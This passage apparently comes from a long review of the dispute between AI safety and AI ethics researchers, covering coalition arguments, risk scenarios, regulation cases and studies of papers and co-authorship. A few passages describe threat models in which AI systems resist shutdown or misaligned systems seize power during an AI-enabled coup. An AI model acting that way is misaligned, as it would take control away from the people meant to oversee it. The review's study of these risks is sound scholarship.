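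Personal history adds to the distrust. Bristow and colleagues describe ethics scholars who lost their jobs for raising problems, then watched people in the safety field gloat over their new fame. Safety researchers remember others treating their colleagues as crazy, and resent the suggestion that their concern is racism in disguise. Sometimes a difference in manners was enough to cause distrust. Safety researchers who attended ethics conferences asked bluntly why people there dismissed the danger of uncontrollable agents. This was a normal way to talk in their own field, but their hosts felt interrogated.

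Some ethics scholars have said they could cooperate with safety researchers if those researchers acknowledged that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, and so helps them continue doing harm, whether or not the risk is real. A safety researcher could accept this without lowering her estimate of the risk.

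## Arguments that both concerns rest on the same values

Häggström finds it strange, at first sight, that two fields should fight when both want AI to benefit society. But nearly everyone who works on AI claims to want that, including investors such as Marc Andreessen who would like companies to build it faster. The goal is too broad to show that safety researchers and ethics scholars have anything distinctive in common. People who want to bring the fields together have looked for something more specific, and several have started with the power of AI companies.

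### One cause

Gideon Futerman, writing as Deogin (2023) on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins *We are fighting a shared battle* with the fact that developers choose to give AI systems the abilities and authority that make them dangerous. He argues that if companies stopped building these systems and people stopped using them, both the discrimination they cause and the risk of extinction would end. A handful of companies make these decisions with little oversight, and everyone else bears the risk without having agreed to it.

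Futerman then argues that this reasoning holds however capable AI is. If language models are only "stochastic parrots", programs that string likely words together without understanding them, then companies are using the promise of AGI as an excuse to impose unreliable systems on people. If superintelligence is close, the same companies are risking everyone's lives. In both cases he would slow or stop the research, counter the hype, and let the public decide whether anyone should build such systems at all. He would do this through competition law, liability for what models produce, copyright suits and controls on computing power. He thinks this could work because smaller coalitions have held back solar geoengineering for at least a decade, and others have restricted genetically modified crops in some regions.

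The main advantage of this argument is that people can join the campaign without first settling the dispute about AI's abilities. But AI companies cause much, not all, of what each field fears. Employers, police forces and benefits offices do much of the present damage, often with cheap software from little-known firms, and breaking up OpenAI would not stop them. Similarly, a terrorist who used a freely available model to design a pathogen, as safety researchers fear, would not need any company to be powerful.

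People can support the same cause without sharing a value. Two neighbours may both want a factory closed, one because it poisons his well and the other because it blocks her view. Futerman accepts this, writing that members of his coalition may have "different underlying ethical concerns, but the same political concern". Elsewhere he also objects that companies impose the risks of AI without anyone's consent. On that view, people who could ruin others and do not answer to them are already doing wrong, even if the ruin never comes. Political philosophers call such unaccountable power over others domination. An ethics scholar who objects to secret scoring of job applicants and a safety researcher who objects to gambling with extinction would then be making the same complaint. Opposition to domination is the best candidate for a value that both sides hold, but some people do not share it, because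 a safety researcher who minds only the danger would accept an unaccountable company that was reliably careful.

Futerman also thinks that each field has something the other lacks. Ethics scholars identified corporate power as the problem and have been better at countering hype, while some safety researchers may have sped up AI development. Safety researchers bring urgency, attention to harms from systems that don't yet exist, and training techniques that have made chatbots less abusive. An alliance also makes people less candid, because they learn not to say things that embarrass their allies.

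### The arithmetic of division

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Peter Park, then his colleague at MIT, tried to calculate how disunity affects a movement's chances of winning. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a contest between a movement that wants to restrict AI to uses that help workers and one that wants to replace workers with it freely. The first movement has split into *m* parts and the second into *n*. They fight a series of battles, and the restricting movement wins the war once its victories outnumber its defeats by *n*, and loses once its defeats outnumber its victories by *m*.

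Let the opponents have *s* times the restricting movement's total strength. Each side divides its strength equally among its parts, and its chance in a battle is proportional to the strength of one part, so the restricting movement wins a battle with probability 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* = *sm*/*n*. Its chance of winning the whole war is then

*q* = (1 − *x*^*m*) / (1 − *x*^(*m*+*n*)),

or *m*/(*m* + *n*) when *x* equals 1.

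If the opponents are twice as strong and form two blocs (*s* = 2, *n* = 2), a united movement has *x* = 1 and wins one time in three. Splitting into two camps raises *x* to 2 and lowers the chance to (1 − 4)/(1 − 16), or one in five. With three camps, it is about 11 per cent. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity always gives the best odds against a strong enough opponent. Splitting can help against a weak or badly divided opponent, which then has to wear down more camps.

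They next ask when people would join the larger coalition if joining required a sacrifice. Let *c* be what each member gives up to join and *V* the value to that member of all the future benefits of winning. Joining is worthwhile if the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by *V*, exceeds *c*. In the example the chance rises by 1/3 − 1/5, or 2/15, so a member should join if *c* is less than about 13 per cent of *V*. So people whom AI has not yet hurt will stay out if they think it never will, if they care little about their own future, or if they expect the movement to lose anyway.

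Park and Tegmark's examples of present victims are artists, actors and writers who are losing their income to AI. They write that in 2022 many artists believed image generators were overhyped and decided to wait, and that within a year the generated images were good enough to compete with theirs. Among other examples from that period, they cite a post in which Emily Bender advertised a podcast episode on whether AI art is really art. They evidently regard some of the ethics scholars' scepticism as part of the problem.

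The calculation assumes that every member of the movement wants the same victory and gains equally from it, which is the point in dispute. It also relies on self-interest. A future victim helps a present one because he expects to be next. That gives him no reason to help a woman whom a face-recognition program misidentifies if he is confident it will always recognise him.

### Small harms that add up

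Safety researchers often rank the two concerns. Häggström quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks being replaced by digital intelligence is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, although people must urgently confront those too. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions whether the two concerns can be separated and ranked.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the usual, decisive scenario, a superintelligent machine pursues some goal, such as making paperclips, and abruptly destroys whatever is in its way. On her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it would once have survived brings it down. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems trivial. A fault begins in one place, perhaps in a model that other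 systems depend on, and spreads through the links between the economy, politics and the military, and the effects feed back and grow. Past some threshold, society can no longer correct itself.

She illustrates this with a story set in 2040, which she calls the perfect storm MISTER, short for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then attackers use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments busy at home cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts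 grow into larger wars.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This only partly answers the objection, because the pandemic also showed that societies can recover from a very large shock. Another objection is that accumulating harms are too complicated to predict. She replies that this is a reason to monitor them, which is sensible policy but leaves the probability of her scenario unknown.

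A sociological criticism is more damaging. In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and others who describe a gradual catastrophe include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People in these scenarios slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas in history people have organised, fought over new technologies and changed their course. He adds that expecting powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives, much as depositors who believe a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. The criticism about missing opposition still applies to Kasirzadeh, who does mention citizens resisting surveillance, but in her account their resistance only leads governments to watch them more closely.

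Jedlička's argument makes the gradual catastrophe seem less likely, but it also strengthens the case for common ground. If strikes, lawsuits and elections keep small harms from piling up, then the protections that ethics scholars defend for people hurt today also make everyone safer later. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also supports this case. It traces a route from AI taking over jobs to people being unable to afford to live, and concludes that much of the prevention would have to come after the technology exists, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. Much of that is ordinary social policy that trade unions and anti-poverty campaigners already work on.

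But the accumulative hypothesis gives people a reason to care about present harms only as far as those harms contribute to collapse. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications. If a benefits office's software wrongly cut off payments to two hundred disabled people in one town, that would be a serious injustice, but it would not bring down a civilisation. A safety researcher concerned only with accumulation could ignore this injustice, while an ethics scholar could not. The hypothesis gives the two fields a good reason to do research together, but they could both accept it and still hold different moral values.

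### Justice or survival

Safety researchers have also written a good deal about power recently. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their societies without any AI plotting against them. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people in order to work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has much less reason to keep its citizens reasonably content than one that depends on their work.

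As AI takes over the work, people lose both kinds of influence. Companies that insist on human employees lose business to companies that don't. The winners use their wealth to push law and public opinion toward replacing more workers, which makes it harder for voters to use the state to protect their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate in time to stop this, and say nobody has a plausible plan for doing so.

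In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues decline to argue about whether today's systems are "ethical or just". By "aligned" they mean only that a system gives people what they want. For example, a shopper in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because countless people, mostly pursuing their own interests, grow it, ship it and serve it. An ethics scholar would want to know how much the people who pick the beans earn. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge in another footnote that the coffee trade has problems, then return to discussing humanity as a whole. People whose communities never had much say over the economy might reasonably wonder how much influence they still have to lose.

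Kulveit and colleagues care about more than survival. They describe a future in which people live comfortably on dividends or a state income while AI systems make nearly all the decisions, and they count this as an enormous loss. They value people's power to govern themselves, which is close to what Gebru and her co-authors wanted for gig workers and migrants. Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, the ethics scholars ask which people already lack that power.

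Other safety writers worry about human tyrants. *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that a small group could use AI to seize power. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and clerks who might refuse an order, and machines that never refuse would remove that check. This looks like a concern for justice, since most people may survive a dictator's rule. But a commenter on the post argues that such a coup could also turn into an AI takeover. Anyone who attempted it would have to trust AI systems to carry it out, with few humans available to control them, which would make it easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves.

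*Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a memo written for a meeting of the movement's organisers, lists the concentration of human power, AI welfare and the governance of space among neglected problems that go beyond "traditional AI safety". The list shows a real widening of concern, but people could include the concentration of power for different reasons. They might object that tyranny wrongs the people who live under it, or fear that advanced AI might make a tyranny permanent, which matters most to those who give great weight to the far future. Someone with only the second reason will worry a great deal about a regime that might last for ever and much less about a governor who uses face recognition against protesters for one term.

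### Agreeing on the law without agreeing why

In *Bridging the Gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021), who both study AI policy, offer a way for researchers concerned with near-term and long-term problems to cooperate that does not require shared values. They apply Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, which they recommend when people cannot settle their disagreement soon and have to act anyway.

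Stix and Maas use three historical cases to argue that division weakens experts' influence on policy. In the early 2000s, a public row between the nanotechnology pioneers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley turned their field into a caricature, and its members missed a chance to influence policy on the technology. Biologists worried about altering genes met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and set common standards, and a united group of arms-control specialists laid the groundwork for the 1972 treaty on missile defence. Three cases chosen to illustrate a point can't prove that unity caused the successes, but Stix and Maas plausibly warn that officials who watch experts quarrel may start to treat them as lobbyists.

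They suggest several policies on which the two groups could agree:

- norms about publishing research that others could misuse;
- international rules on military AI, where the groups had already worked together;
- protection of public debate against AI-generated disinformation;
- limits on technology that lets authorities shape what people believe.

The last of these shows how the method works. One person may support a privacy law to stop the manipulation of voters and consumers today, while another may support the same law for fear that some future regime will use the technology to fix its values in place indefinitely.

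Stix and Maas acknowledge drawbacks to such an agreement. Because the parties have not examined their reasons for agreeing, they can't tell which future question will break the agreement. Agreeing early on one policy may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer a better one. The worst outcome is agreement on a vague principle, such as that developers should be responsible, because it hides the disagreement and produces no rule.

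This argument is the most likely of the arguments for common ground to be right because its claim is the most modest. For the same reason, it is no evidence of shared values. It would apply equally well to people who shared no values but whose interests happened to coincide.

### Fairness, accountability and corporate power

In the arguments above, the same words can refer to different ideas. An ethics scholar who calls for fairness often means repair for past wrongs. If a hospital's software has for years given Black patients lower priority than equally sick white patients, the Black patients have a claim against the hospital because of what it did to them, and the hospital cannot meet that claim by treating other people well. A safety researcher may instead mean that everyone's interests count equally, no matter when they live. On this view, past wrongs give nobody a special claim, and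 a benefit to a million people in the next century is worth as much as the same benefit to a million people today.

The two meanings of fairness can overlap. Many people think that countries that grew rich by burning coal owe something to those who will suffer from the warming, including people not yet born. This is a demand for repair that extends into the future, and safety researchers can make the same kind of demand on behalf of future generations. But when money is short, someone still has to choose between compensating patients who were harmed and reducing a risk to their grandchildren, and the two meanings lead to different answers.

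Accountability raises the question of who should receive the explanation and impose the penalty. Kasirzadeh, drawing on the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, describes four models of how governments and companies handle risk. Officials may weigh measurable costs against benefits. They may open the decision to the public, as America's National Environmental Policy Act does. A central regulator may score activities by risk and inspect the riskiest, an approach she sees in the EU's AI Act. Or companies may organise their own risk management, with the state encouraging or threatening them. Safety proposals tend to rely on expert regulators and companies' own procedures, because few members of the public can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Ethics scholars more often want something like the public model, because the people a system harms know things about it that its inspectors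 do not.

An expert body can meet the literal definition of accountability and still leave the people affected by an AI system with no power. If a regulator hears a company's explanation in private and decides that the risk is acceptable, the regulator has held the company to account, but a warehouse worker fired by the company's system has had no part in it.

Opposition to corporate power has the same ambiguity. The American government, for example, controlled the telephone company AT&T in two different ways. For decades it let the company keep a near monopoly and supervised its prices and service. Then, in 1984, after an antitrust suit, AT&T had to give up its local telephone business, which became seven regional companies. People who fear that AI companies will make a fatal mistake may prefer the first approach, because supervisors can watch a few firms more easily than many. People who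 object to a few executives deciding how everyone else will live have more reason to prefer the second.

### Licensing a few developers

Suppose a government requires a licence to train any model above a certain amount of computation, and gives licences to four companies. In return, the companies must protect their models against theft, let inspectors test them before release and report accidents. Both safety and ethics researchers could describe this as a victory over reckless corporations.

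A safety researcher who counts everyone's interests equally would consider the licence fair because it lowers the risk of disaster for everyone. An ethics scholar would point out that universities, smaller companies and most of the world's countries lose the chance to build such models, while four firms decide which languages their products handle well. Like the committee's offer on the audit bill, the limit exempts cheap hiring software, and people already wronged by AI receive nothing.

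The licensing scheme provides more accountability than the voluntary standards that AI companies signed in September 2026, because a regulator who can withdraw a licence has a real penalty. But the penalty weakens as people come to depend on the companies. Once hospitals and the army use the four firms' models for their basic operations, withdrawing a licence would also shut down the hospitals. The regulator would also get most of its information from the firms, and some of its staff would expect to work for them later. Stix and Maas list regulatory capture among the subjects that both groups should want to study, whatever their concerns about AI, and licensing is a good place to start.

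The two fields disagree most clearly about corporate power, and safety researchers also disagree about it among themselves. If the main danger is that a superintelligent machine escapes, four supervised laboratories are better than forty competing ones. But a government that allows only four gives a small group a legal monopoly, which is worse if the main danger is that such a group will use AI to take over a country. Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive catastrophes and accumulating harms. She thinks the first call for centralised control, like the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, while the second need many watchdogs in different sectors that share what they find. She proposes central oversight of the most advanced models and a network of monitors for everything else. This would help, but to make much difference the network would need authority over the four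 firms as well as the ability to monitor them.

Safety researchers and ethics scholars could improve the law together. Licences could expire after a few years, and people affected by the models could have the right to testify at renewal hearings and to appeal. The law could also bar the four firms from buying one another, make them sell access at regulated prices, and require discrimination audits for systems of every size. Each addition would have a drawback for someone. Hearings would slow the regulator down and might reveal dangerous details, and the audits would do little to prevent a catastrophe. The ethics scholar would have to accept legal privileges for companies that she would rather break up. A safety researcher who supported the audits anyway, or an ethics scholar who agreed to keep some tests secret, would pass the test of weight.

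### Open models and exported chips

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The strongest safety objection to releasing one is that developers can't take it back. If it turns out to help people make weapons, users can remove its safeguards, and copies will remain on thousands of computers. Many ethics scholars see openness as a form of accountability, because outsiders can look for bias without the company's permission. Openness also limits corporate power, since a hospital or a small-language community can adapt the model without depending on a supplier.

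Neither field is unanimous about open models. Safety researchers use them to study how AI works internally, and people have used open image generators to make sexual pictures of women without their consent, which is a present harm. When Stix and Maas proposed joint norms on publishing research, they expected some supporters to worry about abuse of vulnerable people and others about the long-term risks of developing advanced AI in the open. Those supporters might agree to a safety test before release, but they would probably disagree about what to do if a model failed only because of a remote danger and thousands of researchers and small firms were waiting to use it.

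Since 2022 the American government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Many safety researchers who fear a race between laboratories support such limits because they keep down the number of organisations that can build the most capable models. Some people who care about present injustice support them for a different reason, because police can use the chips for surveillance. But the limits also stop Chinese doctors and students from buying the chips, and they protect American AI companies from foreign competition.

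The accumulative hypothesis complicates the safety argument about chip limits. In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, the world becomes less stable partly because it splits into American and Chinese technological blocs and smaller countries have to choose between them. Among people concerned with survival, those who fear a sudden takeover may therefore think chip limits delay the danger, while those who fear a slow collapse may think they bring it closer. Whichever group is right, supporters of accountability have a further difficulty with the policy, because the Chinese researchers who lose access to the chips cannot vote in American elections, and American regulators do not have to answer to them.

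## What published papers and co-authorship show

If safety researchers and ethics scholars have as much in common as Futerman believes, their published work should show it, perhaps through papers on each other's problems or co-authored papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what the papers are about, and Roytburg and Miller examined who wrote papers together. Both pairs would like the fields to work together more closely, and neither set out to measure values.

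### Four ways to treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected all 1,775 papers that the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES published between 2018 and July 2025. Safety researchers have no equivalent conferences, so the two took an existing collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added work from 35 laboratories and other sources, for a total of 1,780. Some of these organisations, such as the Center for AI Safety, exist to prevent catastrophe, while others, such as Google Research and Meta, publish on almost every area of computing.

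They gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions or the dispute between the fields. A paper scores 1 if it never touches on either, 2 if it includes a passing citation, 3 if the subject is a major thread, and 4 if it is the central topic. Integration measures how far the paper combines the two fields' concerns. A paper scores 1 if it stays inside its own field or treats the other only as an opponent, 2 if it mixes topics in passing, 3 if it explicitly argues that the concerns are connected, and 4 if it proposes a joint method or policy that serves both fields.

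Scores of 1 and 2 count as low, and the combinations give four modes. The counts by field for coexistence are calculated from the published percentages.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) |
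| Critical bridging | high | high | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) |

A paper on bias in mortgage software that never mentions AI safety would score 1 and 1, which is disengagement. An essay that attacks the whole idea of superintelligence might score 4 and 1, which is confrontation. A safety paper that argues opaque models threaten both fair treatment and human control, without discussing any work by ethics scholars, might score 2 and 3, which is coexistence. If it also set out the dispute between the fields and proposed an audit to serve both, it would count as bridging.

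GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, scored the papers from their full texts, which were available for all but 19. Of about 3,500 papers, it classified 95.4 per cent as disengagement. The other 163 were split between coexistence (72), bridging (59) and confrontation (32). A reader who knew the dispute only from newspapers and social media would expect far more confrontation.

Most of the hostility in print comes from ethics scholars, whose papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. Safety researchers more often write papers that combine the two sets of concerns, and they mention the other field more. About 40 per cent of safety papers refer to AI ethics, while 25 per cent of ethics papers refer to AI safety. Most of these references are superficial. Among ethics papers that refer to safety, 5.5 per cent are confrontational and 4.8 per cent are attempts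 to bridge the two fields.

The word "disengagement" is harsher than the evidence supports. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scores measure only silence. The mortgage researcher may have had nothing to say about rogue AI, and the same goes for many of the papers on the safety side. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled the risks in the whole collection, the most common of their safety risks was "suboptimal modeling choices", with 282 papers, compared with 37 for systems that improve themselves and 34 for systems that resist being shut down. An engineer who makes a robot learn faster has little reason to discuss discrimination, so we can't infer from his silence whether he cares about it.

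The label "compartmentalised coexistence" also understates how far some papers connect the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a mode in which each side acknowledges the other only rhetorically, but a paper needs an integration score of at least 3 to be placed there, so it must explicitly argue that the two fields' concerns are connected. These 72 papers may interest anyone looking for common ground as much as the 59 that discuss the quarrel.

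To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves read the 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 drawn at random from the rest. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. For example, if chance would produce agreement on 50 papers in 100 and the judges agree on 70, kappa is 0.4. Kappa was at first a modest 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The two researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures are less reassuring than they look, because the researchers were no longer scoring the papers independently of the model.

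The sample of 100 also leaves room for papers that the model missed. If the model had wrongly filed two of them under disengagement, that rate would imply about 67 misfiled papers overall, which is a lot compared with a total of 163. The broad finding would still hold, since disengagement would remain above 93 per cent, but comparisons between groups as small as 6 and 26 papers could easily change.

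Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the wording of titles and abstracts over time and found the safety and ethics papers becoming more alike, mostly because safety papers increasingly resemble the average ethics paper. This might mean that safety researchers are taking up social questions. It might also mean, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, that people in both fields now write with the same chatbots.

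### Discrimination, accountability and power in the papers

Some of the vocabulary of justice, such as "injustice", "disparity" and "recourse" (a person's means of challenging a decision), appears almost exclusively in the ethics papers, as do methods that give the people affected a part in designing a system. "Catastrophic" appears almost entirely in the safety papers.

The fields come closest on whose values an AI system should follow. Safety researchers have developed ways to train models on human preferences, and ethics scholars have asked whose preferences those are. About 31 per cent of both the bridging and the confrontational papers include work on moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged ones. People who want to join the fields use a safety method to answer an ethical question, while their opponents deny that anyone can combine the values of people who disagree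 into a single set for a machine to follow.

Papers discuss discrimination more often as a risk than as a problem to solve. It appears as a risk in half of the confrontational papers, 47 per cent of the bridging papers and 42 per cent of the coexistence papers, compared with 35 per cent of the disengaged ones. Techniques for measuring or reducing unfair outcomes appear in 30 per cent of disengaged papers but only 18 to 25 per cent of papers in the other three modes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the same for opaque automated decisions, which writers often raise as a risk without offering a way to explain them.

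These gaps are not good evidence that people who engage with the other field only pretend to care about fairness. When researchers make dozens of comparisons, some gaps will look large by luck, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh required stronger evidence for each one, and these gaps did not meet that standard. The type of paper could also explain them, because a paper about how two fields relate is usually an essay, and essays seldom contain algorithms. None of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers offers a technique for making models robust against attack either, though a fifth of the disengaged papers do. That is no reason to think safety researchers only pretend to care about robustness.

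Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read the 163 papers and group their arguments into 15 themes. One theme, on accountability, is that public oversight needs knowledge and enforceable authority, which covers matters such as auditing and accident reporting. Surprisingly, it came up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that try to bridge the fields, but in only 1 of the 21 ethics papers that do. It also came up in 7 of the 26 confrontational ethics papers.

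In this small group, safety researchers raised the idea that ethics scholars are best known for, while ethics scholars raised it mainly when attacking safety. One of the safety papers calls, as an ethics scholar might, for someone to "establish and enforce audit reporting standards independent of the firms being audited". But the 21 bridging papers are a poor guide to what ethics scholars want. Across the whole collection, 153 papers deal with audits, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that ethics scholars have done substantial work on auditing. Scholars who specialize in audits may see no need to discuss AI safety when writing about them.

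The fields also expect different things of governance. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics scholars mostly treat it as a way to establish who is liable and hold them to account, while safety researchers are more concerned with keeping systems reliable from design to retirement. The two witnesses to the audit bill differed in the same way, though neither field wrote these papers to make a point about the other.

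Corporate power gets less attention in the papers than the public argument would suggest. One of the two researchers labelled every paper with up to three risks after reading its title and abstract. Bias in automated decisions came up in 843 papers, gaps in liability and accountability in 161, and companies' capture of regulation in 75. Some papers on open-weight models connect the two fields' worries about power by discussing who controls the models and who can afford them, as well as who might misuse them. About one in seven papers in each of the three rare modes discusses whether competition between developers undermines precautions. These papers largely agree that it does, but they differ on whether companies and states could credibly promise to cooperate.

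The papers are most useful where they show that one field's remedy causes harm by the other's standards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote research which found that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups. For example, a filter meant to stop a chatbot from producing abuse may learn to block the ordinary speech of people who are often abused. A safety team's response to that discovery is better evidence of how much it values fairness than its statements in favour of it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to study such conflicts systematically and ask who bears the harm.

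They recorded 1,254 cases in which a paper took a position on a particular risk or remedy. Of these, 71 per cent expressed support, 26 per cent conditional support and 1.4 per cent, or about 17 cases, outright opposition, although 32 of the 163 papers confront the other field. Even the fiercest critics seem to object mostly to how the other side frames and ranks problems. This result needs an independent check because no human coded the same papers for comparison, and a language model may tend to classify disagreement as agreement.

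Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh were looking for shared problems, and they say they set aside the two communities' moral and political commitments and any goals that might be mutually exclusive. They also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", the approach Lazar and Nelson advocate, because it was unclear to them how it differed from other safety work. That excluded an area where the two communities would naturally meet. Their results show that a few people in each field work together on discrimination, oversight and corporate control, but not why they do so or what the other 95 per cent believe.

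### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept every paper that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. On 225 papers they had sorted by hand, the keywords caught 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers. They also let in many papers that did not belong, with false alarm rates of 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. Roytburg and Miller therefore used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers that were not mainly about either field. Two people checked a sample of its decisions and closely agreed with them. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

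Roytburg and Miller used the model to filter the papers and keywords to classify them as safety or ethics. Each paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matched divided by its total number of keyword matches. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between means mixed. Only 9.5 per cent of papers were mixed. Roytburg and Miller labelled people the same way, by combining the scores of each person's papers.

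The lists treat "transparency" as an ethics keyword but "AI transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" as safety keywords. A scholar who studies whether rejected loan applicants can understand the bank's explanation could therefore count as a safety researcher. Gemini's instructions gave, as an example of safety research, a method for making language models less likely to generate harmful content, but many people who work on that have never written about catastrophe. The study's "safety" category is therefore much wider than the group of people who quarrelled with Gebru and Bender.

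Roytburg and Miller left out everyone with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 people, and linked any two who had written a paper together. Their main measure is homophily, the share of these links that join two people in the same field.

In a hypothetical group of six researchers, Ana, Ben and Chloe work on safety, and Dev, Ema and Farid work on ethics. The three safety researchers have all written with one another, which makes three co-authorship links. Ema has written with Dev and with Farid, and Chloe has written with Dev, which brings the total to six. Five of the six links are within one field, so homophily, the share of links within a field, is 5/6, or about 83 per cent. The share is lower for each field alone because the link between Chloe and Dev is counted in both. Three of the four links that involve a safety researcher are within safety (75 per cent), and two of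 the three that involve an ethics researcher are within ethics (67 per cent).

Roytburg and Miller report that homophily, the tendency to co-author with people in one's own field, is 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, the overall figure would be about 50 per cent.

Chloe has more co-authors than anyone else in the invented network. Removing her would cut the only link between the fields and raise homophily to 100 per cent. Roytburg and Miller removed the people with the most co-authors from the real network. Homophily rose to 85.8 per cent without the top 100 people and to 90.7 per cent without the top 400, who make up about 9 per cent of the network. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected individuals.

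They also linked papers that shared an author. This network was less divided, with homophily of 71.2 per cent, because someone who writes one paper with safety researchers and another with ethics scholars links the two papers even if the two groups of co-authors never meet.

Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors carried 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between safety researchers and ethics scholars. Their abstract mistakenly attributes more than 85 per cent of the bridging connections to 5 per cent of papers, and the version they published in July 2026 repeats the error. This is the most quoted claim about how fragile these connections are. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same people, the best-connected 5 per cent still carried 86.4 per cent of the chains. Nearly all of the concentration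 therefore comes from some researchers writing with a great many others, rather than from the division between the fields.

The co-authorship distance between the two fields is also modest. Five or fewer co-author links connect 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics scholar, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels are shuffled. Ethics scholars are slightly further from one another on this measure, with only 15 per cent of pairs connected within five links. Within seven links, the gap between the fields is not statistically significant.

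### What mixed authors do to the headline

Roytburg and Miller describe their 83.1 per cent as the share of collaborations between people who focus exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. Their own definitions rule this out, because when people from opposite fields write a paper together, at least one of them no longer works in only one field. If Chloe, a safety researcher, and Dev, an ethics scholar, write a safety paper, Dev no longer works only on ethics. If they write an ethics paper, Chloe no longer works only on safety, and if the paper covers both fields, this applies to both of them. A network limited to people who work in only one field would therefore always have homophily of 100 per cent.

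The real network must therefore include mixed authors, and Roytburg and Miller must have put each of them on one side, presumably the side that matched more of their keywords. For every link between the fields, the percentages imply about 2.77 links within safety (0.735/0.265) and 2.14 within ethics (0.682/0.318). That puts 4.92 of every 5.92 links inside a field, which is exactly 83.1 per cent, and leaves none for a mixed category.

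This matters because mixed authors are the largest group. Of the 4,564 people with at least two papers, 2,328 (51 per cent) were mixed, 1,233 were pure safety researchers and 1,003 were pure ethics scholars. A more accurate headline would be the milder claim that about five in six collaborations join people who lean the same way. If Chloe and Dev had a category of their own, only two of the six links in the invented network, Ana's with Ben and Ema's with Farid, would join specialists in the same field.

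The 51 per cent figure also doesn't show how many researchers have reconciled safety and ethics. Someone with nineteen papers on jailbreaking and one that mentions data privacy counts as mixed, and the more a person publishes, the more likely a stray keyword is to appear in their work. Among all 20,690 authors, most of whom had only one paper, 18.3 per cent were mixed.

Joint papers also inflate the apparent division, because each one counts towards the score of everyone who wrote it, so co-authors tend to get similar labels. For someone with only two papers, a single collaboration supplies half the evidence about which field she belongs to. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because it breaks the connection between the labels and the papers that produced them. The division is probably real, since so few papers combine the two subjects, but the study exaggerates its depth by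 an unknown amount.

Co-authorship is also better evidence of contact than of shared belief. People write with their supervisors, students and nearby colleagues. Researchers who agree about every question of justice could still never meet, and two people could write a technical paper on explanations without discovering that they disagree about everything else. Roytburg and Miller call their findings a measure of social and institutional separation, and suggest that the obstacles are more social than intellectual. If they are right, giving researchers from both fields a place to meet might help.

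### A shared association

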